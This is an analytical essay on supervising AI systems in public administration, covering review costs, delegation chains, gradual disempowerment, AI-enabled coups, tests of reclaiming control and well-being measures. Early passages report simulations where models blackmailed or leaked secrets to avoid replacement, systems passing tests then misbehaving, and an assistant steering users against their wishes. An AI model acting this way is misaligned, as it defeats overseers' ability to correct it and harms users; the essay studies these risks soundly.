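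A contract gives an AI system an incentive only if the system's behaviour can respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it. If a system behaves the same whatever reward its instructions mention, penalties in the contract can influence only the vendor. These penalties may still be worth having, because vendors do respond to money. For instance, a vendor paid by the amount of text processed can profit by quietly substituting a cheaper model.

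Kolt thinks incentives often address the wrong problem, because AI systems tend to fail from a lack of competence rather than motivation. For example, a customer-service system may give wrong answers because it can't handle an unfamiliar case. Rauba and colleagues put more weight on conflicting goals. They cite simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals. Because the scenarios left the models few alternatives, the simulations show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

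This disagreement affects how much a supervisor can learn from a test. An incompetent system makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, so a good test will find many of them. A system with a conflicting goal might behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Passing a test is therefore better evidence that a system is competent than that it is loyal.

A system can also serve its principal badly without having any intentions. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for a shopping assistant that recommends more expensive products to users it infers are wealthy, even if they ask it not to. A supervisor can test for this by submitting the same request for a rich user and a poor one and comparing the prices of the recommended products, without having to determine what the system intends.

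Speed and copying make an AI system's mistakes more harmful. A system can make thousands of decisions before anyone reads the first. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes and agree with one another, so a second copy's opinion is less useful than that of a second human official, who makes different mistakes from the first.

However, supervisors can also do things with an AI system that they can't do with a person. An office can record every document the system read and every action it took. It can rerun an old claim with one fact changed, such as the claimant's nationality or irregular wages, to see whether that fact affected the result. This test doesn't work on an official, who remembers her first decision and may not know her own reasons. An employer who dismisses a careless official has to start again with someone it doesn't know, but if a vendor corrects a fault in an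 AI system, the office can test the new version on last year's claims, and the correction then reaches every copy at once.

### How much should the office review?

Suppose the office's system makes 10,000 decisions a month. One per cent are wrong, and each error costs the office £500. Human review costs £4 per decision, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors in the decisions they review. The office can also score decisions by risk, and the riskiest 20 per cent contain 70 per cent of the errors.

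| Policy | Cost of review | Errors left | Loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | £0 | 100 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Review everything | £40,000 | 40 | £20,000 | £60,000 |
| Review the riskiest 20 per cent | £8,000 | 58 | £29,000 | £37,000 |

Reviewing every decision costs more overall than reviewing none, because a review costs £4 and prevents an average loss of only £3 (0.01 × 0.6 × £500). Among the riskiest fifth of decisions, 3.5 per cent are wrong, so a review prevents an average loss of £10.50, compared with about £1.13 among the rest. With these figures, a decision is worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong is above about 1.3 per cent. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth is therefore the best of the three policies. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, it has a monitoring cost of £8,000 and a residual loss of £29,000.

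Darapaneni and colleagues offer a model that also allows errors to spread. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how much unreviewed errors make one another worse. The average cost per action is then

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

When h is less than c and errors spread, the office minimizes total cost by leaving a share (c − h)/(2βh) of actions unreviewed, up to a maximum of 1. If β is 1.5 and the expected harm is 0.3 times the cost of a review, the office should leave about 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 0.8 times that cost, it should leave about 8 per cent unreviewed.

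Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that the model's parameters are illustrative. The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm. The office's expected harm per decision is £5 and a review costs £4, so under this assumption the office should review every decision. But real reviewers miss errors, so that would be the most expensive of the three policies.

### What the sum leaves out

The £500 figure is an average of ordinary errors. Suppose the system also makes a £2 million error once every three years on average, perhaps by sending the wrong file to every claimant. This adds about £56,000 a month to the expected loss. If the risk score can't identify such cases, reviewing the riskiest fifth catches only 12 per cent of them, and the expected total rises to about £86,000. Reviewing everything catches 60 per cent, for an expected total of about £82,000, so it becomes the cheaper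 policy.

An office with one year of records would probably never have seen such an error, so it would choose the wrong policy even with good data. Making the worst actions impossible is usually safer than relying on reviewers to notice them. For instance, the office could deny the system permission to send bulk mail.

The sum also counts only the office's own losses. If each error costs the affected family another £1,500, the total harm per error is £2,000. Reviewing everything then costs society £120,000 a month, and reviewing only the riskiest fifth costs £124,000. The office still prefers to review only the riskiest fifth, because that costs the office itself £23,000 less. Making the office compensate families in full would remove the conflict, as long as families discover the errors and claim.

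The 100 errors may also share a cause. If they do, finding one can lead the office to the others, so review is worth more than calculated. A random check of 500 decisions costs £2,000 and has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error. It also covers decisions rated safe by the risk score, and without such checks the office would never learn that the score had stopped working.

Finally, reviewers can hide the system's faults by fixing them. In the example, they correct 42 errors, so a manager who sees only the final decisions finds 58 mistakes and may conclude that the system needs less review. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes this as an information gap created by the corrector rather than the agent. Changing how anyone is paid wouldn't close the gap, so the office should record the system's original decision beside the corrected one.

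### Would better technology remove the information gap?

Rauba and colleagues give two replies to the objection that, if an AI system's records can be complete, better tools for reading them might eventually leave nothing hidden. The first is that people may be unable to interpret the calculations that make up a model's reasoning, even when they can see all of them. The model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to those calculations, as in the case of Alice's assistant. The second is that monitoring will remain costly, since there would otherwise be little reason to delegate.

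The first reply is fairly strong given the current state of research. The second goes too far, because people also delegate when doing a task is harder than checking it. It may take hours to find a route that visits thirty towns in under 900 miles, but only a minute to add up the distances. For tasks like this, better technology could remove nearly all the gap that matters, because the principal can judge the result without knowing how the system found it.

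In many official decisions, the right answer may become clear only after an investigation. An office that screens claimants for fraud, for example, rarely investigates people the system cleared, and more detailed records of the system's calculations can't show whether those people committed fraud.

AI could still make review much cheaper. If an AI reviewer cost 10 pence per decision and caught 60 per cent of errors, reviewing all 10,000 decisions would reduce the office's total to £21,000. But if the reviewer were built on the same model as the system it reviewed and made most of the same mistakes, it might catch only 20 per cent. The total would then be £41,000, which is worse than having people review the riskiest fifth. An office choosing an AI reviewer should therefore care more about how much its mistakes differ from the system's than about its price.

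Better observation also doesn't fill the gaps in the instructions. An office that could see everything its system did would still have to decide whether closing a complaint quickly was what it wanted.

### From citizens to the system

The office is itself an agent, because citizens delegate to a government, which hires a vendor to build and run the system. Each principal in this chain sees only part of what the next agent does and passes on a simplified version of what it wants.

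A vote covers hundreds of issues, so it conveys almost nothing about how to screen a housing claim. The government turns a general wish for fair and affordable benefits into a contract with targets for cost and speed, and the vendor trains and configures the system to meet those targets. Information also gets lost on its way back to voters. The vendor may truthfully report that 99 per cent of decisions are correct, even though most of the errors in its records affect part-time workers. The minister sees the 99 per cent figure, and the public may see only an annual report.

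Darapaneni and colleagues model the loss of a principal's intent along chains of AI systems that delegate to one another. If each link loses a share ε of the intent, the share lost after k links is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At 3 per cent per link, the loss is 14.1 per cent after five links and 26.3 per cent after ten.

The 3 per cent is an illustration, and the links in a public chain are unlikely to be equally good. Suppose the vote conveys half of what citizens want from the benefits system, and the other two links each preserve 97 per cent of what reaches them. About 47 per cent gets through all three links, and perfecting the later two would raise this only to 50 per cent. Citizens would gain more from a channel that bypasses the vote, such as a parliamentary committee that can question the vendor directly, or a survey of claimants that neither the vendor nor the ministry runs.

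A chain can also grow without the principal's knowledge, because some AI systems can start other systems to do part of their work. Under the common law rules that Kolt describes, an agent may appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach her. The office could apply a similar rule to its system. It could also prohibit any system in the chain from giving another more authority than it has, so that a system that is only permitted to read claims can't create one that pays them.

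The party with the authority to decide that an AI system should stop may not have the power to stop it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the mandate, which entitles a system to act for someone, from the operational power to shut it down. A city council could withdraw its mandate from a screening system and still have to wait for the vendor to switch it off. The contract should therefore give the council a way to block the system's decisions without the vendor's help.

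## Checking whether people could still take the power back

A forum needs leverage, meaning a way to make actors worse off if they ignore the forum. The barons behind Magna Carta had soldiers, and they went to war when King John had the pope annul the charter about ten weeks after agreeing to it. Modern forums rely on cooperation instead. A tribunal can make the benefits office repay the cleaner because clerks will process the payment and the office would face courts, police and voters if it refused. A city council that has to wait for a vendor to switch off its screening system has already lost some leverage. Some researchers worry that people in general could lose their leverage.

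### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen even if no AI system ever plotted against anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
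3. If AI systems do most of that work, the influence that comes from being needed disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, because people who earn less have less to spend and employers can easily replace strikers.
4. Firms and governments will replace people anyway, because those that hold back will lose to competitors that don't.
5. A loss of influence in one area makes it easier to lose influence in the others.
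6. People could therefore permanently lose control over their future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

The economy illustrates the second step. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A company that sells coffee has to please people who mostly earned their money by working. Governments similarly need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and any of them can refuse. Even harmful ideas have needed living followers, so beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to die out.

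Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The fifth step is a response to the objection that governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. This would protect people's incomes, but it would move the problem from the economy to the government, because people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

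The third step is the most doubtful. A person's vote counts the same whether or not she has a job, so Kulveit and colleagues need evidence that governments stop listening to people they don't need.

### Evidence from states that live on oil

Part of their evidence comes from European history, where rulers who needed taxes and soldiers gradually gave their subjects more rights and services. This evidence is mixed, because the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work on public schooling they cite, found that governments often expanded primary schools after internal conflicts to teach obedience. A state that needs its people may discipline them instead of giving them power.

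They also point to "rentier states", which get much of their money from abroad, usually by selling oil, and so have less need to tax their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and the country's democracy score five years earlier. He estimated that oil would lower the score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995.

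Ross also tested whether taxation could explain oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue through taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Taxation may therefore explain part of the effect, though the link faded when he used tax levels from two or three years earlier. His tax measure is also a poor guide to AI because it combines taxes on wages with taxes on company profits, so a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would look the same in his data as one that taxed workers.

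Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states might differ from other countries in ways nobody had measured, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. There were signs of this problem in Ross's own study, where the effect of oil lost statistical significance when he controlled for fixed differences between countries.

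In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and raised two objections. First, foreign companies took much of the oil money until the 1970s, so most of the two centuries of data could not show what happens when governments receive it. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Second, Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison had no control group, so it could not show whether an oil state that became slightly more democratic was changing much more slowly than the rest of the world. This is roughly what happened after 1980, when countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

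The point about control groups is convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimate that a large rise in oil income (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect of oil begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

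Andersen and Ross mention in a footnote that oil income helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies. This is the most important finding for today's democracies. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, people with established rights may keep them, but it will be harder for others to win theirs.

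However, even the richest oil state needs soldiers and clerks who are willing to follow orders, because oil money can pay them but can't do their jobs. AI might remove this check by doing those jobs, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

### How much governments depend on wages

Across the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions each provide roughly a quarter of tax revenue, and taxes on company profits provide about an eighth. Part of personal income tax falls on dividends and rent, so direct taxes on work provide somewhat less than half of the total. But taxes on goods and services provide about another 30 per cent, and people pay much of that out of their wages. The American federal government depends on individuals even more, with individual income tax and payroll taxes making up about 84 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

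Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year: £45 billion from taxes on wages, £30 billion from sales taxes, £12 billion from taxes on company profits and £13 billion from other sources. If wages fell by half and sales tax revenue by a quarter, it would lose £30 billion. To replace this from company profits, it would have to collect £42 billion from them, up from £12 billion. Some of the increase would be automatic, because money that companies stopped paying in wages would become profit. But if a country's companies rented their AI systems from abroad, most of the profit might be abroad too. In that case the country would be poorer, and its government would not be much like that of a rich oil state.

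A government that could tax the profits would rely on fewer taxpayers. In Ireland, ten companies paid about half of all corporation tax in 2023. Ireland is still a healthy democracy, but its finance ministry has to consider what those companies might do. If corporation tax replaced most taxes on work, they would have the sort of leverage workers have now.

### Objections and replies

People might keep their property and their votes even if nobody needed their work. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, yet they own a lot, vote in large numbers, and receive generous public spending. The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, that if AI systems used the same laws as people to keep the peace among themselves, they would have reason not to rob people, because doing so would weaken laws they relied on.

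The example of retired people is only partly reassuring, because workers expect to grow old and often have retired parents, while AI systems have neither reason to protect people who no longer work. Hanson's argument is stronger, but it applies only to what people already own. Suppose households and AI-run businesses each hold half of a country's wealth, and household wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while the businesses grow by 10 per cent. After thirty years, households are almost two and a half times as rich, but their share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues cite a similar historical case, in which England's landed aristocracy kept its estates during the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats were not left destitute, so the case supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Households' share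 of the wealth would fall much less if most of them owned stock in the AI-run businesses.

AI could also help citizens supervise institutions. A local newspaper could have a system read every contract its council signs, which few could afford to pay a person to do. There is some evidence that AI can also help people act together. In experiments with more than 5,000 participants in Britain, published in *Science* in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind had an AI system write statements that groups with different political opinions could support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

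But institutions can use the same tools, usually with more money and with records that outsiders never see. Finding a fault also doesn't give citizens the power to correct it. If the newspaper discovers a rigged contract, it still needs a prosecutor who will act or voters the council fears. AI would therefore help citizens most where forums already work.

A third reply is that well-aligned AI systems, which reliably do what their users want, could protect those users' influence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing "AI delegates" that argue for people's interests at machine speed. Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar have similarly called for systems that answer to their users rather than to the platforms that supply them.

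A good delegate can help a person use the bargaining power she has, but it can't create power she lacks, just as a brilliant lawyer can do little for someone with no legal claim and nothing to offer. Delegates might also give each person good advice that is bad for everyone. A shop owner's delegate could warn him that replacing staff with AI weakens workers in general, and still correctly tell him that he'll go bankrupt if he is the only one who doesn't do it. To prevent this, delegates would have to negotiate agreements that bind everyone, and somebody would have to enforce them.

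In a later essay, Kulveit compared many of these replies to a shell game. People discussing the economy assume the state will fix the problem, and people discussing the state assume that voters or culture will. This criticism is fair for any reply that relies on a single institution, but less fair for the suggestion that several partly working institutions might together keep working long enough to write better rules. The record of democracies with oil somewhat supports that suggestion.

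Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think limits on AI's role would mostly delay it, because companies and countries have more reason to evade a limit the more it costs them.

### When a system obeys a few people perfectly

Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to try to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what happens if someone does try. In the scenario it examines, AI systems work exactly as intended but obey only a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company. The research organisation Forethought published the paper.

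People who seize power have always needed many others to help them, and those others can refuse or hold back, which perfectly obedient machines would not do. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Within three hours, 190 members had got into the chamber and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

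Copies of one AI system are a weaker check on a plot than separate people, because the copies are likely to all respond in the same way. Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1 per cent. If twenty copies of an AI system with the same 20 per cent chance of refusing replace them, and all respond in the same way, the chance that all obey is 80 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but their choices still vary much more than those of copies.

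Davidson and his co-authors worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems built with secret loyalties, and only a few people having access to the most capable systems. They propose mostly institutional remedies. Systems in government and the armed forces should follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Independent auditors should check for hidden loyalties. No single person should control the most capable systems, and governments should avoid relying on one supplier for their armed forces.

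These proposals would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide, but someone has to decide which orders are illegal. A soldier who refuses an order may have to justify himself before a court martial. When an AI system refuses, whoever trained it largely made that decision in advance. If a private company trained it, the government would need the company's agreement to use its own army. The rules for refusal should therefore be public, and a legislature should approve them before any crisis.

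Everybody would know who gave the orders in a coup of this kind, so there would be no responsibility gap, but no forum would be able to do anything about it.

### Four tests of whether people can take a system back

An organisation can check whether it could take back control of a particular decision, even though it can't settle these arguments about society. People need to be able to see what the system does, contest it, replace it and manage without it. A written promise is weak evidence that they can do any of these, so the organisation should test each one. The benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions a month is a convenient example.

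An outside auditor could test whether people can see what the system does by choosing twenty past decisions at random and asking for the records behind them. The office using the system passes if it can produce them within a few days without asking the vendor's permission. The office should also be able to list every place where the system acts without approval, including any work the system passes along a chain of other systems.

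To test whether people can contest an AI system's decisions, the office should look at what happened after claimants won their appeals. Claimants can win most appeals while the office keeps using the rejected method on everyone else, as happened in Robodebt. The office should therefore measure the time between a ruling against a method and the last decision that relied on it.

Replacing the system may be legally possible but too expensive. Suppose an office pays its vendor £5 million a year and a rival would charge £4 million, but moving the records and retraining the staff would cost £6 million. Over a five-year contract, switching would save only £5 million in fees, so the office stays. The vendor can raise its price to £5.2 million a year before leaving becomes worthwhile. The office can reduce the vendor's power by owning its data, storing it in a format that rivals can read, and giving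 a second vendor a small share of the work from the start.

Managing without the system is the hardest test, because an office loses the ability gradually and may save money by losing it. Suppose 200 caseworkers once decided 50 claims each a month, and only 30 remain. If the system stopped, they could decide 1,500 claims a month, and the backlog would grow by 8,500 a month. If hiring and training replacements took six months, 51,000 claims would be waiting by the end. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of ability to start even before AI systems take over a job, because people stop training for work they think machines will soon do.

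The office could run a drill in which staff handle all urgent claims for a week with the system switched off. The May 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's health service suggests that this is worth doing. The service had to shut down its computers, and hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating patients, using pen and paper in place of the computers. Full recovery took about four months. The hospitals coped because doctors and nurses still knew how to do the work, but a benefits office with 30 caseworkers might not be able to cope.

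Keeping spare staff costs money, so the right number depends on how much harm a stoppage would do. An office that sends tax reminders could wait a month for a new system, but one that pays people's rent needs enough trained staff to keep payments going, even if they have little to do on a normal day.

Individual offices could pass all four tests even if the country as a whole would fail them. For example, if every council used the same model, each could have a plan to switch to the same rival, which might have the capacity to serve only ten of them. A national auditor should therefore count how many public bodies depend on each supplier and how many plan to rely on the same replacement.

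### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track power over AI across a whole society. It sets out a framework and leaves the choice of measurements to experts. The index would start with four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which includes the general public.

For each pair of groups, the index would describe how much power one has over the other by recording the resources behind that power, the ways of using them, which parts of the other group's behaviour they can affect and how strongly, and what each side gives up by using the power or complying with it. When a technology company funds university research, for instance, money is the resource, funding is the way of using it, and the choice of research topics is what it affects. Kim and colleagues warn against reducing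 this to one number, because different kinds of power may not be comparable. They also don't aim for equality, since a government should have more power than a company to make rules.

To choose the measurements, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own until the answers settle. Anonymity matters because some of the experts would work for the companies whose power the index measures. Some measurements would still be crude. For example, they say the index could count a company's press releases to estimate its influence over public debate.

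The four tests apply to one system, and a council could use them to find out that it must hire more caseworkers before it renews a contract. The index could show that technology companies were gaining power over every council at once, and so might give early warning of the concentration that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

But the index deliberately measures the power of groups of people, not the power of AI systems. If companies, governments, universities and the public all lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, the disparities between them would stay the same, and the index might show no change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that track AI's influence more directly, such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make. Accurate data on the second would be difficult to collect, because a director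 who signs whatever the software proposes would probably report the decision as her own.

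## Choosing a measure of human well-being

A council that can switch off its screening system still needs to know when to do so. The benefits office assumed that average life satisfaction was the right measure when it set its floor of 6.5. It could have used claimants' income, their health or the share who keep their homes, and it might then have picked a different policy. Governments and researchers mostly use five kinds of measure.

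| Measure | What it counts | Where the data come from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | Goods and services produced | Business surveys, tax and spending records | Most unpaid work, who gets the income, damage to nature |
| Human Development Index | Life expectancy, schooling and income | Population statistics, household surveys, national accounts | Inequality within a country, political freedom, how people feel |
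| Life satisfaction | People's ratings of their own lives | Household surveys | People outside the survey, harms that people have got used to |
| Capabilities | What people are able to do and be | Questionnaires and official records | Many options that people have but never use |
| Dashboard | Several indicators side by side | All of these sources | A verdict when the indicators disagree |

### GDP and the Human Development Index

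Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of what a country produces. It rises when a family pays a carer to do what a daughter used to do for free. A pound of output also counts the same whoever receives it. If AI systems doubled a country's output and nearly all the extra income went to a few owners, GDP per head would double even if most households became poorer.

Output and well-being can also diverge without any such upheaval. *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026), a bulletin from Britain's Office for National Statistics, reports that GDP per head at the end of 2025 was 0.7 per cent above its level at the end of 2019, but average life satisfaction was still below its pre-pandemic peak. The share of adults who called their health good or very good had fallen from 76.0 per cent in late 2020 to 70.9 per cent. Before the pandemic, life satisfaction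 had broadly tracked GDP per head, so a government that used GDP as a proxy for well-being would have had little reason to expect the change.

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, combines income with health and education. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) define it as the geometric mean of three indices, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

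HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Each index runs from 0 to 1, and Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the limits. A life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 for health, and 85 years scores 1. Education is the average of two scores, one for the years of schooling adults have had (out of 15) and one for the years a child can expect (out of 18). An income of $100 per person scores 0 and $75,000 scores 1, on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of income adds about 0.1 to the income score.

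UNDP's *Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) ranks Georgia (0.844) above Brunei (0.837), though Brunei's income per head of $75,827 is more than three and a half times Georgia's $20,753. Brunei scores 0.85 for health, 0.69 for education and the maximum of 1 for income, while Georgia scores 0.84, 0.89 and 0.81. An ordinary average would put Brunei slightly ahead, by 0.847 to 0.845. The HDI uses the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when scores are uneven, so Brunei's income makes up for less of its weakness in education.

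The HDI works for comparing countries over decades, but it is nearly useless for supervising one AI system, because a city could wrongly refuse housing benefit to thousands of families without any visible effect on life expectancy for years.

### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Surveys can detect such an effect sooner because people report their own well-being directly. The ONS asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). It also asks how worthwhile they find what they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt the day before.

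HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which British officials use to compare policies, converts answers about life satisfaction into a unit called the WELLBY. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. Suppose an AI system helps 2,000 tenants claim money they are owed, and this raises their life satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year:

2,000 × 0.3 × 1 = 600 WELLBYs

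The Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the gain is worth £7.8 million. The Treasury's low and high values of £10,000 and £16,000 per WELLBY give £6.0 million and £9.6 million. If the effect lasted only six months, these amounts would halve.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* bases the lower one on the amount the government already used for a year of life in full health, and the higher one on research into what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. The guidance is now several years old, but when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update it, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

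An office that puts a price on well-being can calculate a floor instead of picking a round number. This example treats the benefits office's costs as pounds and ignores inflation since 2019. Milder screening costs £20 million a year more than strict screening and raises average satisfaction by 0.5 points, which is worth £6,500 per claimant, so it is worthwhile if the office has more than about 3,100 claimants. Generous screening costs another £20 million a year and adds 0.3 points, or £3,900 per claimant, so it needs more than about 5,100. An office with 4,000 claimants should therefore choose milder screening, and one with 6,000 should choose generous screening.

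The arithmetic is easy, but showing that the system caused the 0.3 points is much harder. The Treasury puts most confidence in well-designed randomised trials, but acknowledges that there are few for well-being. The city could run one by offering the system to a random half of its tenants first. Because people's answers typically have a standard deviation of around 2 points, the city would need about 700 answers from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. A small office could not detect a difference of that size and would have to rely on results from elsewhere.

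Economists more often value a change by what people would pay for it, and the two methods can give quite different answers. The Treasury guidance describes a study of customers of Anglian Water, a British water company. Researchers valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property when they used its effect on life satisfaction, but at £101,500 when they asked people about reducing the risk of a flood. The higher figure comes from people who had been flooded, which counts in its favour because people often predict their own happiness badly. But the researchers could not rule out that something else about the flooded households had lowered their satisfaction.

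### Adaptation, survey scales and missing people

People get used to many changes, so a survey can understate a harm that is still going on. Suppose an AI system cuts a disabled man's home care from ten visits a week to six. His life satisfaction falls from 6 to 4, then climbs back to 5.5 over two years as he gives up trying to go out. A survey in the third year would show a loss of only half a point, though he is as housebound as he was in the first week.

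The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that measures based on happiness or desire understate what people lack when they have long been poor or oppressed, because they learn to want little and to enjoy what they have. But someone who rebuilds a good life after losing a leg may really be doing well, and it would be condescending to overrule her. People also don't fully adapt to everything. According to the Treasury guidance, unemployed people's life satisfaction stays low for as long as they are out of work, and people don't seem to get used to noise or disagreeable working conditions. Surveys would therefore detect some lasting harms that an AI system might cause, such as lost jobs, better than others.

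Survey answers also depend on how people use the scale. One person may call an ordinary life a 7 and another call the same life a 5. If each person uses the scale consistently, an office can avoid the problem by asking the same people before and after a change and comparing only the differences. Comparing differences doesn't help if the steps on the scale are unequal. Suppose half of one group answer 5 and half answer 7, while everybody in a second group answers 6. Both groups average 6, but the first is better off if going from 6 to 7 is a bigger improvement than going from 5 to 6, and the second is better off if it is a smaller one.

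In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang reversed standard findings in nine areas of happiness research by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. The usual reply is that most people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal, and that large effects, such as the effect of unemployment, survive considerable stretching. This is reasonable for large effects, but a small difference, such as 0.1 points between two ethnic groups, would be poor evidence that an AI system treats one of them worse.

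Some people are missing from the data. The British survey behind the national figures samples more than 300,000 adults a year but excludes anyone under 16 or living in a prison or care home. An AI system that allocated places in care homes could therefore make residents miserable without changing the national average. An office that surveys only the people it pays has a similar problem, because refusing an unhappy claimant removes him from the average, so it should survey everyone who applied.

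*The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) treats deciding whose well-being counts as the first difficulty in evaluating any technology. An evaluator could count only a country's citizens, or also include other residents, people abroad, future generations, or animals, and data can't settle the choice. A developer that tests a system on its paying users has already made that choice, perhaps without noticing. Future generations can't answer surveys, so a measure has to represent them through things they will need, such as a stable climate, or leave them out.

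### Capabilities

Sen proposed instead to measure what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. A man who fasts for his religion and a man who can't afford food may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat more. Income is a poor guide to capabilities because people need different amounts of it to do the same things. A wheelchair user with an average salary can do less than her neighbours if the buses have no ramps.

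Kasy compares capabilities with the set of options that economists assume a person chooses from. In standard theory, a person's welfare is the value she gets from the best option in her set, judged by her own preferences. A capability measure is based on the set itself, with all the legal, social and economic limits on it. It therefore avoids much of the problem of adaptation, because the man who has stopped trying to go out still can't go out, however satisfied he says he is.

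The main difficulty is that nobody can observe the options a person didn't take. Researchers can ask about them instead. In ICECAP-A, a British questionnaire for evaluating health and social care, adults choose among statements about how far they can be independent, feel settled, have love and friendship, achieve things and enjoy themselves. But people may misjudge their own options, and somebody has to decide which options belong on the list. Sen declined to set a fixed list because he thought the choice should depend on public discussion and the measure's purpose. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten, including bodily health and control over one's environment.

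Capability measures are especially relevant to AI systems that hold power, because people could lose influence without becoming unhappy. If an AI system ran a city so well that residents stopped going to council meetings, and the council then abolished the meetings, average life satisfaction might not change, but a measure that included the ability to contest public decisions would fall. Life satisfaction can reflect some of this loss, since the Treasury guidance cites research in which people sometimes preferred a worse outcome from a process they considered fair, but only if people notice how the decision was made.

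### Dashboards and IEEE 7010

A dashboard shows several indicators separately. The OECD's well-being framework covers current well-being, including health, work, housing and social connections, as well as the natural, economic, human and social resources that support future well-being. The ONS has a full dashboard of about 60 measures, and in February 2026 it added a set of seven that it planned to update every quarter: life satisfaction, trust in other people, trust in government, self-reported health, GDP per head, greenhouse gas emissions per head, and the share of young people not in work, education or training.

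A global version may follow. In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed independent experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to recommend a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. *Counting What Counts* (2026) is the group's report. According to the United Nations, its dashboard has 31 indicators, many of them from the existing Sustainable Development Goals.

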